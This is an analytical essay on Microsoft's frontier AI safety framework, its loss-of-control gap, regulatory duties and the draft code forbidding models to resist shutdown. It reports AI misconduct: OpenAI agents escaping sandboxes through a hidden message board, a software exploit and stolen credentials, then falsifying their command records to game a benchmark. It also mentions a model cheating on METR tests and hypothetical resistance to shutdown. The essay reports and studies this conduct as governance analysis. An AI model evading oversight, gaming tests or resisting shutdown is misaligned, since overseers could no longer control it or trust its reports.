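The framework comes closest to Suleyman's proposals on openness, because a published autonomy rating would partly provide the public declarations he has asked for. Always publishing the pre-mitigation rating as well would be more informative, since every model Microsoft releases should be rated low or medium after mitigation. The framework doesn't specify which of the two ratings Microsoft will publish, and it allows the company to withhold commercially sensitive information.

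### When AI does part of the research

The biggest difference concerns self-improvement. Under the framework, a model reaches the critical level for AI research only when it can "fully automate" that research. If AI did half of the work instantly, research would go twice as fast, and if it did 90%, ten times as fast. The real gains would be smaller, because experiments take time and computing power however fast an agent writes code. Still, a company could speed up its research a great deal without reaching Microsoft's critical level.

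Some companies are already well into partial automation. OpenAI announced in the September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), OpenAI says its agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. This is not full automation, because people still choose the research priorities and decide whether to train a larger model.

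Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI is speeding up progress as well as activity. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own work on AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

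Anthropic's own policy has a threshold for this situation, which applies when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI's work on research is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic says only that it "may imminently" do so. Under Microsoft's framework, a model with the same effect would not be critical as long as people still did some of the research.

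Anthropic's threshold depends on faster progress, which a company can measure only once it is happening, and the company must then separate AI's contribution from that of extra computing power. Microsoft can in principle test a model's abilities earlier, but it gives up much of that advantage by waiting for full automation.

The condition on cost narrows the critical level further. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents cost up to $23,000 a day, which is more than most researchers earn in a day. Those agents may be doing the work of several people, so they could still be good value. But a model that fully automated AI research at great expense would not meet Microsoft's description, however fast it worked, even though a wealthy company might be happy to pay for it.

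In Microsoft's defence, a model that can do half of AI research can probably also do several days of coding, so it would often be rated high and trigger a review. But that review mainly concerns release, and self-improvement would probably begin before then. Suleyman's earlier condition for self-improvement, human oversight, is more useful because it can apply long before automation is complete. It is also easy to meet in name only. If AI proposes, runs and checks a thousand experiments and a person approves a weekly summary, that person will understand very little of what they approve.

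### Autonomy as a product

Microsoft loses few customers by making a model refuse to help with weapons, but autonomy is something it sells. With GitHub Copilot, for example, programmers can give an AI agent a task and come back later to finished code. Improving such a product also moves its model closer to a high risk rating under the framework.

This also affects how executives weigh benefits against risk before a release. The benefits of autonomy, such as hours saved and subscriptions sold, are easier to measure than the risk, particularly if earlier agents have caused no serious harm. An executive can approve slightly longer tasks and slightly wider permissions each time, always with a reasonable argument, and end up with the highly autonomous system that Suleyman said Microsoft should not build.

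Microsoft could make this less likely by limiting permissions at each autonomy level. An agent that can work for several days might need a person's approval before it spends money, changes a live system or starts training another model. Customers would still get most of the benefit of long tasks, and testers would have specific limits to check.

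## Loss of control: a risk named but not yet given a threshold

In February 2026, Microsoft added loss of control to its framework. This entry covers whether people could still stop a model, while advanced autonomy covers how much work a model can do alone. Loss of control is the entry closest to what Suleyman has warned about since 2023, but Microsoft has not written any risk levels for it.

### What the definition covers

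Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms", so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down when it is deployed. Microsoft doesn't explain the three adjectives, so these examples are only illustrative. An adaptive model might notice which commands trigger a review and avoid them. A deceptive model might deliberately do badly on a safety test. A self-reinforcing model might copy itself to other computers, or earn money to rent them, becoming harder to stop the longer it ran. Suleyman's "silicon species" would be self-reinforcing because it would have its own income and assets.

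The definition covers more than being unable to switch a model off. A model that let people switch it off but resisted retraining would also count, because people could no longer reliably modify it. But all three mechanisms are things the model does. People could also lose control by giving an agent so much important work that it became too disruptive to turn off, even if the model were perfectly obedient.

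"Reliably" has to be defined with a number. Suppose testers tell a model to stop mid-task 1,000 times, and five times it finishes the task first. That is a 99.5% success rate, but if a company needed to stop 100,000 running copies at once, about 500 would carry on. That might be harmless if the copies were summarising documents, but very serious if they were attacking a network.

The words "when deployed" are the biggest problem in the definition, because it is unclear whether Microsoft counts internal use as deployment. The California and New York laws that Microsoft cites as reasons for the revision both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. If Microsoft means the same thing, the definition would not cover a model that escaped control inside its own laboratories. More charitably, the words may describe when the harm would happen, with testing done earlier, since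 Microsoft writes of evaluating models "in a pre-deployment context". Microsoft could remove the ambiguity by deleting the two words.

### What testers can do without levels

The framework's appendix has a table of four levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but two sentences on loss of control. Microsoft writes that it is "studying and progressing methods" for dealing with the risk. It also writes that it is researching how to evaluate models for the risk and how to set "appropriate risk acceptance criteria", meaning how much of the risk it would tolerate.

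Microsoft promises to score each model on every tracked capability using the framework's thresholds, and most of the procedure depends on those scores. If testers saw a model ignore five stop commands, they could record this but would have no loss-of-control threshold to compare it with. Without a score, the finding would not trigger the stronger security or further review that Microsoft requires for models rated high or critical. If engineers then retrained the model and it ignored only two commands, testers could not say whether two was low enough.

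Taken literally, the framework would block the release of any model that reached this stage. Staff have to show the executives that they have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, and nobody can show that for a capability that has no defined levels. Microsoft is very unlikely to have intended this. Its staff probably either use their own judgement or leave loss of control out of the case they present, and outsiders cannot tell which.

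The other categories will catch part of the danger. A model that could outwit its operators would probably also be good at hacking or long tasks, and a high rating for either leads to extra security and review. These categories would be less likely to catch a model of modest ability that pursued its own goals.

The general pause clause probably still applies, since it covers any "risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate" and Microsoft lists loss of control among the risks it tracks. The ordinary meaning of "a risk" is broad enough to include it, although a lawyer could argue that the clause covers only risks with ratings, because it follows a sentence about lowering ratings. But no test result obliges anyone to use the clause, so Microsoft would pause if somebody senior became worried enough and resume when that person was satisfied.

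### Why Microsoft added the risk

Microsoft describes the revision in its change log as an update following the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, New York's RAISE Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53). The log doesn't mention Suleyman or humanist superintelligence, which he had announced three months earlier.

Microsoft seems to have added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its tracked risks in February 2026 mainly because of the European Code. The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires every signatory to assess those two risks as well as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which Microsoft already tracked. Microsoft's wording is also very close to the Code's, which describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify,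 or shut down a model". Neither American law lists manipulation as a catastrophic risk.

Microsoft didn't copy the tendencies that the Code lists as possible causes of loss of control, such as a model seeking power or resisting changes to its goals. Its definition covers only what a model is able to do. Ability is easier to test, because testers can tell a model to evade its monitors and see whether it succeeds. But the definition doesn't distinguish a model that can evade monitoring and never tries from one that tries often, though the first is much less worrying.

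The framework lists only capabilities that Microsoft believes could emerge in the "short-to-medium term", and leaves more speculative ones to researchers. Adding loss of control therefore makes it Microsoft's official position that a model could escape human control fairly soon.

### What the three sets of rules require

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code is a voluntary way to meet them. The Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists Microsoft as a signatory. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show compliance another way.

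The Code is the most demanding of the three on loss of control. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. They can use other criteria for risks that tiers don't suit, but not for the four listed risks. Each company's framework must also describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. That estimate resembles the public declarations Suleyman called for in December 2025. Microsoft's published framework contains no such estimates for any risk.

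On its face, the published framework falls short of the Code. Microsoft has two possible defences. One is that the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, while the EU's AI Office gets the full text, so the missing tiers could be in the unpublished version. That is unlikely to have been true in February 2026, when Microsoft wrote that it was still researching its criteria. The better defence is timing. The duty applies only to a company with a model that poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP, and the company then has about four weeks after notifying the Commission to finalise its framework. Microsoft may not have had such a model in February, but this defence will no longer apply once it does.

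California's law, in force since January 2026, is looser. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for such risks. Microsoft could argue that two sentences about its research describe its approach, though in very little detail.

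New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). It largely copies California's law. But the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles thresholds, and Microsoft's two sentences would be harder to defend under that standard. A state office will also be able to make further rules.

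| | EU Code and AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2 August 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Generally above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Loss of control | Measurable tiers | A description of the developer's approach to thresholds | The same, "in detail" |
| Publication | A summary where necessary, with the full text going to the AI Office | The framework, with limited redactions | The framework, with limited redactions |
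| Following one's own framework | Required of signatories, who review their compliance at least yearly | Required by law | Required by law |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The European fines come from the AI Act as passed in 2024, which delayed the Commission's power to impose them on these developers until August 2026. The American penalties are small for Microsoft and far smaller than the cost of halting a large training run.

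The size of Microsoft's models determines which of these duties bind it today. The two state laws apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue, which Microsoft easily exceeds, and have trained or started training a model above 10^26 FLOP. Microsoft writes in its change log that it changed how often it updates the framework to match its "regulatory obligations", so it evidently expects the rules to apply.

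The state laws may also discourage companies from setting precise thresholds, because they penalise a company for breaking its own framework. If Microsoft promised to pause whenever a model evaded its monitors in more than 1% of tests, California could fine it for continuing at 2%. As long as Microsoft promises only to study the problem, it has hardly any commitment to break. The European Code counters this incentive by making measurable tiers compulsory.

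Both states are more specific about what happens after something has gone wrong. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The duty applies even if nobody was hurt. California allows 15 days for the report, and New York allows 72 hours. Under the European Code, a developer has five days to report a model that has copied its own weights out of secure storage. Microsoft therefore already needs a way to recognise these events, and it could use the same descriptions as triggers for a pause.

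The state rules may not last. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Meanwhile, more states are acting, and by October Illinois had also passed a frontier-AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If Congress overrides the state laws, the European Code would be the main outside pressure on Microsoft to define the missing levels, unless the federal law required them.

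### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI wrote its own *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, so it is a good indication of what a company in Microsoft's position could have published. OpenAI sets three tiers for loss of control.

| Tier | How well the model works alone | How well it can evade control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives people only in narrow situations, when strongly prompted |
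| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of test, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect evasion or rule it out |

OpenAI gives examples that testers could use. A model in the second tier can insert hidden software flaws that survive an expert's review, and one in the third can gain resources while people actively try to stop it. In some cases, OpenAI also applies its framework to models it uses only internally, if the danger is that they get around oversight.

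Each of OpenAI's tiers combines skill at work with skill at deception, so a model that was excellent at programming but poor at deception would fit none of them. OpenAI doesn't quantify "reliably" or list the safeguards each tier requires. The third tier is also hard to apply because the tests may no longer work by the time a model reaches it. OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI improving itself.

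OpenAI, another signatory of the Code, also leaves out a required category. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and argues that monitoring products after release works better for that risk than testing models beforehand. Harmful manipulation depends more than the other risks on how people use a product. Microsoft leaves it out too, but it also omits loss of control, for which testing before release matters far more because it may be hard to recall a model that has already escaped.

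### Whether the science is ready

Microsoft's best argument for not yet setting a threshold is that nobody knows how to test properly for loss of control. A model that can deceive its developers may also be able to deceive its testers, and the better it is at deception, the safer it will look. A badly chosen threshold could then do harm by falsely reassuring executives. Because the state laws require a company to follow its own framework, Microsoft would also have to apply a bad threshold until it revised the framework. METR seems to share some of this caution. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, warns that its safeguards may not be sufficient for the risks they accompany.

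These difficulties are real, but Microsoft faced similar ones when it wrote levels for autonomy in February 2025. Tests of autonomy were also at an early stage, so it described the levels in words rather than numbers. It could have done the same for loss of control and revised the levels later, since it expects to revise the framework "significantly over time".

Testers can also learn a good deal without knowing a model's motives. They could tell a model to complete a programming task while secretly adding a flaw, and have a second model watch for it. If the monitor caught all of 300 attempts, testers could be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that it misses no more than about 1% of such attempts. If it missed 60, the company would know it could not rely on that monitor. Somebody would still have to decide whether 1% was acceptable, and the model might have deliberately underperformed.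 But Microsoft's testers already make a similar judgement when they decide whether a model gives "meaningful" help with a weapon.

Some of the relevant behaviour turns up in tests designed for something else, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests of task length. The cheating isn't loss of control, but a company could reasonably want a rule for what to do when its own model behaves like that.

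While the research continues, Microsoft could treat any model with a high autonomy rating as high for loss of control until its tests showed otherwise. OpenAI reports taking a similar approach, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Microsoft's rule would sometimes delay a harmless model, but that is acceptable if the alternative is having no rule.

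Microsoft has not published any levels since February. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* that the company released its latest transparency report in early September 2026. In its online summary, Microsoft mentions a new programme for risks from frontier capabilities, as well as partnerships with government institutes to improve testing, but gives no criteria for loss of control. The framework's next yearly review is due by February 2027, a month after New York's law takes effect.

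### Suleyman's rule and the burden of proof

Suleyman's pledge and the pause clause differ most when nobody knows whether people could control a system. The pledge would stop the system's development, while the clause would let Microsoft continue until it had identified a risk it couldn't handle. Microsoft is less likely to identify such a risk without risk levels or agreed tests for loss of control.

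The European Code is closer to Suleyman's position here than Microsoft's own framework is. Signatories agree to "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests and safeguards that might fail. "Acceptable" is a lower standard than proof, and each company chooses its own risk tiers, so a company could make the test easy to pass. But before going ahead, it must still judge whether the risk of losing control is acceptable, which requires deciding how much of that risk it would accept. By signing the Code, Microsoft has already agreed to something like Suleyman's default, but it has not yet written that default into its framework.

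Suleyman's statements may also have a little legal weight. California forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, which can include a model evading control. If Suleyman speaks for Microsoft, the rule could cover what he says. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a sincere promise that Microsoft later broke would probably not break it. Claiming that one of its models had passed loss-of-control tests that Microsoft never ran would be much riskier.

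## The draft code of conduct for Microsoft's models

Microsoft has not set risk levels for loss of control, but it has drafted a rule that its models must never resist correction or shutdown. The rule is in a separate document, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which describes how the company wants its own MAI models to behave. Suleyman told Reuters that the code was a constitution of sorts for Microsoft's future models, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

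### A draft for the models of 2027

Microsoft AI published the draft on 14 September 2026 and opened it to public comment for six weeks. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet training any models on it. The company plans to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide its models in 2027 and beyond. As of 5 December, it does not appear to have published the revision yet.

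The MAI models now on sale, such as MAI-Thinking-1, therefore learned their behaviour from something other than the draft code. If one of them ignored a command to stop, it would not break any rule that Microsoft has adopted.

The schedule fits poorly with Microsoft's own explanation for the code. The company wrote that recent hacking campaigns by AI agents "prove that there's no time to waste", according to Woollacott. Some of the 37 pages probably need public debate, such as the rules on what a model may write. But few people would object to a rule against resisting shutdown, and Microsoft could have started training models to follow it immediately.

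The code also applies only to Microsoft's own models, not to those it hosts for others, as Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. Microsoft also pays to use Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic trains on its own constitution. A Microsoft customer could therefore be using a model trained on quite different rules, which Suleyman has publicly attacked.

### What the code requires

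Microsoft's overriding aim in the code is to keep people in meaningful control of AI. The code starts from the premise that "people matter more than AI". The software developer Manton Reece (2026) quoted this line with approval and read the code as rejecting the idea that AI could one day be humanity's peer.

Some of the rules are absolute. Models must not help anyone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, produce violent or sexually explicit content, or carry out offensive cyberoperations. They must not try to evade human oversight or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). According to Reuters, they must also communicate in ways people can understand.

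The ban on evading oversight should also stop a model from expanding its own role. Suppose a company asks an agent to sort its invoices, and the agent gives itself access to the payment system to finish sooner. The agent may mean no harm, but the company is now supervising an agent with powers it did not approve.

The ban on cyberattacks is hard to apply because security teams attack their own systems to find weaknesses. They often use the same commands as criminals, but with the owner's permission, which a model usually can't verify. A model that refuses every such request will be of little use to defenders, but criminals can lie to it if it takes users at their word.

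The code's chain of command determines whose instructions the model follows in such cases. In a typical chain, the developer's rules come first, then the instructions of the business that built the product, then those of the person using it. Hennis, who writes for businesses that deploy AI, warns them in the headline that the code "Puts You Second", presumably behind Microsoft. This ordering helps with control because a customer can't switch off the shutdown rule by telling the model that finishing the job matters more.

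### What counts as resisting shutdown

An absolute rule suits shutdown better than it suits most behaviour, because if a model's judgement has gone wrong, developers can't rely on that judgement to tell it when to stop. Anthropic generally prefers to teach its models judgement, because models can apply rules badly in situations nobody foresaw. But it also uses a few "hard constraints" for the most dangerous behaviour, since fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test.

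Even so, "never resist" needs a definition. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could corrupt them by stopping instantly. It would be sensible for the agent to warn the operator and take two seconds to reach a safe point, but taking two hours would be resistance. Microsoft has to set a limit somewhere in between, and it would probably do better to set one for each product than to let the model decide.

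Microsoft also has to decide whose stop commands an agent should obey. An agent that reads web pages may come across a stranger's instruction to stop. If it obeys, anyone can sabotage its work, but if it obeys only verified commands, it might ignore a frightened employee who has no password. Stopping by mistake usually does less harm than carrying on by mistake, so Microsoft should let far more people stop an agent than start one.

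### When breaking a rule counts as failing the task

Microsoft's models would also have to treat any violation of the code as a failure. According to Reuters, this responds to the concern that AI can go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. The rule matters because developers train agents by scoring their attempts at many tasks and reinforcing whatever scored well. If graders look only at the result, training also reinforces cheating that succeeds.

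The rule depends heavily on catching violations. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks when it works honestly and 90% when it breaks into other systems for help. Graders give zero to any attempt in which they notice a break-in. If they notice one in five, the agent still earns full marks on 72% of tasks (80% of 90%) by cheating, so training will favour cheating. Honest work scores better only if graders notice more than a third of the break-ins.

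The attack on Hugging Face shows why graders might miss many violations. In the essay *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Suleyman describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents received one instruction, to get the highest possible score on a benchmark. Each was supposed to be in a sealed environment, but they built a message board inside an internal software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They then combined a previously unknown software flaw with stolen credentials to reach the internet, and falsified their records of the commands they had run. A grader who trusted those records would have rewarded the agents for breaking the rules and hiding it.

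The rule against hidden reasoning is meant to help here, and it partly makes up for Microsoft's decision in February to drop automated monitoring of models' reasoning from the framework's examples. But the rule has a similar weakness. If graders penalise a model whenever it writes down a plan to cheat, it may keep cheating without writing down its plans.

### How the code differs from the framework

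The code sets rules for models, while the framework sets rules for the company that tests and releases them. A model could follow the code perfectly and still get a critical pre-mitigation rating for cyberattacks, because that rating excludes the effect of its training to refuse.

| Behaviour | Draft code | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | Never | Tracked as loss of control, with no risk levels |
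| Offensive cyberoperations | Forbidden | Rated from low to critical |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Forbidden | Rated from low to critical |
| Violent or sexually explicit content | Forbidden | Left to Microsoft's general AI governance programme |
| A model that breaks the rule | Counts as having failed | Safeguards, another rating and a decision by executives |

Microsoft could use the framework's testing procedure to check whether its models meet the code's standard for shutdown. It could count any resistance to shutdown as evidence of loss of control, and require the executives to consider it before release. The February 2026 framework can't refer to the code, because Microsoft had not started writing it. Reuters reports that the draft took five or six months, so work began in March or April.

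Reuters's summary of the shutdown rule doesn't mention a test, an enforcer or a link to the framework. Unless the final code supplies all three, Microsoft won't have to do anything in particular when a model breaks the rule. Microsoft AI wrote the code and trains the models, so its staff would probably be the first to discover a breach. Under the framework, the executives who approve releases judge risk ratings, not compliance with a code.

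Microsoft could make the shutdown rule far more binding by writing it into the framework, because California's law requires large developers to follow their frameworks but not their codes for model behaviour. However, developers can be penalised for not following their frameworks, which gives Microsoft a reason to keep the two documents separate.

### How Microsoft could test the shutdown rule

"Never resist shutdown" is a goal for training, and training often falls short. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Anthropic promises to be open about the gaps, for example in the system cards it publishes with its models. Microsoft could make the same promise for each MAI model.

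*SpecEval* (2025) provides a method for checking whether a model follows its developer's rules. One model answers prompts, and a second judges whether the answers follow a given statement in the developer's specification. *SpecEval* mainly used the same company's models for both jobs, to test whether a company's rules, model and judge agree with one another. Such agreement is a reasonable minimum, but a judge from the same company may share the first model's blind spots, and a model's answer to a question about shutdown is weak evidence of what it will do.

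Testing an agent's actions would be more informative. Testers could give an agent a long task and order it to stop near the end, when stopping would waste the most work. They could leave it a way to disable the stop command and see whether the agent used it. They could also send the command through another agent, because agents might behave differently in a group than alone.

Microsoft would learn more if it ran these tests now, because it did not train the current MAI models on the code and can use them as a baseline. If they obey 98% of stop commands and the 2027 models obey 99.9%, the code has probably helped. Without the earlier figure, nobody would know whether the code had contributed to a good result in 2027.

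### Suleyman's case against training models to think about their welfare

Two days after the draft appeared, Suleyman published *A warning about ‘model welfare’* on his website. Much of it concerns consciousness, but he also makes an argument about control that is directly relevant to the shutdown rule.

Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, which it wrote mainly for Claude to read. In it, the company says it does not know whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally) but considers the question "live enough to warrant caution". Suleyman thinks a model that learns that it may be a moral patient will come to act as if it deserves freedoms and protections. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic教AI相信自己有权利，以后更难关掉* reports his concern that such a model might not accept being shut down, removed or given less computing power. He writes that control "may well be impossible" if AI more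 capable than all of humanity believes it has rights.

This argument has some merit. Language models learn from their training text how characters behave, and human writing is full of prisoners who want to escape. But telling a model that its moral status is uncertain is very different from teaching it that it may resist being shut down. Researchers could measure that difference by training two copies of a model, one without the passages about welfare, and comparing how often each resists a command to stop.

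*Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman also objects to Anthropic's wish for Claude to "feel free to act as a conscientious objector". But refusing a task is different from resisting shutdown, because the developer can still turn off or retrain a model that refuses. Microsoft's own code depends on refusals, since a model has to say no to a user who wants help with a weapon. Suleyman worries that Claude may refuse Anthropic itself, and developers could have trouble if a model refused to help them fix it.

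The argument may be stronger when applied to people than to models. When Anthropic retired its Claude Opus 3 model, it interviewed the model about its preferences. The model said it would like to keep sharing its reflections, so the company gave it a blog. The blog didn't reduce anyone's control. But a company that gets used to granting its models' requests may hesitate to switch off a model that asks to stay on, even if the model does nothing to resist.

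### The replies

Anthropic takes model welfare seriously mainly because it might matter. In *Exploring model welfare*, the company cites a report by experts, including the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that AI systems might soon be conscious and highly agentic, and that such systems might deserve moral consideration. It has since acted on this in small ways. Elgan (2026) reports in *Is AI conscious?* that Anthropic's usage policy has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude since 12 November 2026, and ridicules the idea. Anthropic says the rule is for extreme cases and does not apply to model testing, so researchers can still run shutdown tests on Claude.

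Anthropic also does not treat welfare as permission to resist. In its constitution, it allows Claude to object and refuse, but asks it not to use deception, sabotage or escape to avoid shutdown or retraining. Microsoft wants much the same behaviour. The two companies disagree about whether a model is more likely to behave this way if its developer explains the reasons and admits to doubts or if its developer tells it that it is a tool, and neither can settle this by argument.

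Suleyman supports his case with the Hugging Face attack, asking readers to imagine the same agents believing that people had unfairly imprisoned them. The attack also shows the limits of his case, because the agents escaped, deceived people and covered their tracks only to get a benchmark score. One agent was told that it could proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Agents can evade control without caring about their own survival, because being stopped gets in the way of almost any goal, and keeping talk of rights out of the training data would not change that.

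Other critics worry about what happens if developers train models not to claim consciousness. In *Mustafa Suleyman's seemingly conscious AI post*, a LessWrong discussion of an earlier Suleyman essay, one reader expected a truly capable AI to think of itself as conscious whether or not it was. The first time an AI argued for its own consciousness well enough to persuade sceptics would be "a 5-alarm fire for AI safety", and a ban on such claims would suppress that warning. Suleyman could answer that a claim is not a warning if the developer trained the model to make it, which is his complaint about Claude. That answer is an objection to training a model to speculate about its feelings, but not to letting it report something its developer never taught it.

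This is also a problem for Microsoft's code. If a model's reasoning ever included a wish to avoid being switched off, supervisors would need to see it, and the rule against hidden reasoning would require the model to show it. But a rule that penalised the model for talking as though it had wishes would encourage it to hide that wish. Microsoft could avoid the conflict by applying such a rule only to what models tell users, not to their private reasoning.

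Suleyman has a commercial interest in this criticism. Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic, and in June he said that Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays Anthropic for its models, as Constantin notes. A customer who believed his warning would have a reason to choose Microsoft's models instead. But he has held this view for some time. AINauten's *Microsoft AI head calls out Anthropic for acting like Claude is conscious* reports that, in an interview on the Decoder podcast, he called it "really, really dangerous" for Anthropic to speculate about consciousness in Claude's constitution.

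### What could change his mind

In November, Suleyman softened one part of his position. He wrote on X that he had not meant AI could never be conscious, and that he would change his view if evidence emerged that AI systems were conscious or deserved welfare, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*. He still thought building conscious AI would be "reckless". By about 1 December he was criticising Anthropic again on the Forward Future podcast, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*.

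Suleyman did not say what evidence would persuade him, and his other views rule out much of what researchers could offer. He gives no weight to what Claude says about itself, because Anthropic trained it to talk that way. He also thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, and if so, a computer program's behaviour would be weak evidence at best. Researchers would presumably have to find something inside a model that its training text could not explain, and then agree on what it meant.

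Such evidence would not weaken his argument about control, which is about what a model believes about itself and applies whether or not the belief is true. But the evidence would make the shutdown rule much harder to justify to anyone who thought the model had interests of its own. Microsoft would then need a better reason for the rule than the premise that people matter more than AI.

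## Satya Nadella's doubts about AGI and what they change

Suleyman has spent the past year promoting superintelligence, while his boss, Satya Nadella, has a reputation for not believing in AGI. That reputation is only half deserved, so it may not fully explain why Microsoft has been slow to write rules for AI that escapes control. Nadella thinks AGI is badly defined and has complained about the hype, but he was already talking about AI systems "out of control" in February 2025. By October 2026 he was writing about containment in much the same terms as Suleyman.

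### The interview of February 2025

Nadella gave a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the same month that Microsoft published the first version of its framework. In *Satya Nadella*, Patel promised listeners an explanation of "why he doesn't believe in AGI but does believe in 10% economic growth". Patel asked him whether AGI, meaning AI that automates all the mental work people do on a computer, was "a thing". Nadella answered that he had "a problem with the definitions".

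His objection was that mental work keeps changing. If an AI agent sorts his email, his new job is to review the three drafts it selects for him. If AI learns to do that too, "there will be a third thing". This is a fair objection to any definition that requires AI to match people at all tasks, as Suleyman's does. It is a weaker argument about what AI will be able to do, because if AI could learn each new task within a week of somebody inventing it, most people would call it AGI. Patel similarly pointed out that horses are still useful on some terrain, but nobody employs millions of them.

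Earlier in the conversation, Nadella said that rich countries were growing at about 2% a year, or roughly zero after inflation, and that anyone who compares AI to the Industrial Revolution should be able to show growth to match. He said it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for the industry to announce that it had reached AGI, and that the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth and in about seven at 10%. Nadella also had a financial reason to belittle such announcements, because OpenAI's board could still end Microsoft's rights to its technology by declaring AGI.

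Someone who thinks 10% growth is possible can hardly be sceptical about what AI can do. Patel pointed out that such growth would add about $10 trillion a year to a $100 trillion world economy in which wages total only about $60 trillion, so AI would have to do or assist a large share of all work.

Growth is a sensible test of whether AI has brought economic benefits, but it would be a very late sign of danger. It depends on how widely people use AI, and Nadella told Patel that companies would be slow to change how they work. A laboratory could have a model that helps design a pathogen, or that does most of its own research, long before economists saw any effect in the statistics.

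Patel asked twice whether superhuman intelligence might arrive while Nadella was chief executive. Nadella talked about the law the first time and about wages the second. On the law, he said that nobody can deploy a powerful AI system today unless a person takes responsibility for it, and that no society would accept "AI did that" as an excuse. He thought that AI "takeoff", in which AI rapidly improves beyond anyone's control, "may be a real problem", but that the courts would become a problem sooner.

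Before letting an agent work for weeks inside a large company, Nadella would want guarantees that it would stay in its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and control over where the code it wrote could run. Patel objected that AI systems with web search were already outside the sandbox.

### How his view has moved

In November 2025, weeks after the new OpenAI contract freed Microsoft to pursue AGI, Nadella showed Dwarkesh Patel and the analyst Dylan Patel around a new data centre, Fairwater 2. Dwarkesh Patel says in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* that Microsoft was building several Fairwaters, and that just one of their buildings was more powerful than any other AI data centre in existence. Despite his doubts about the term AGI, Nadella was spending heavily on the computers that people would use to build it.

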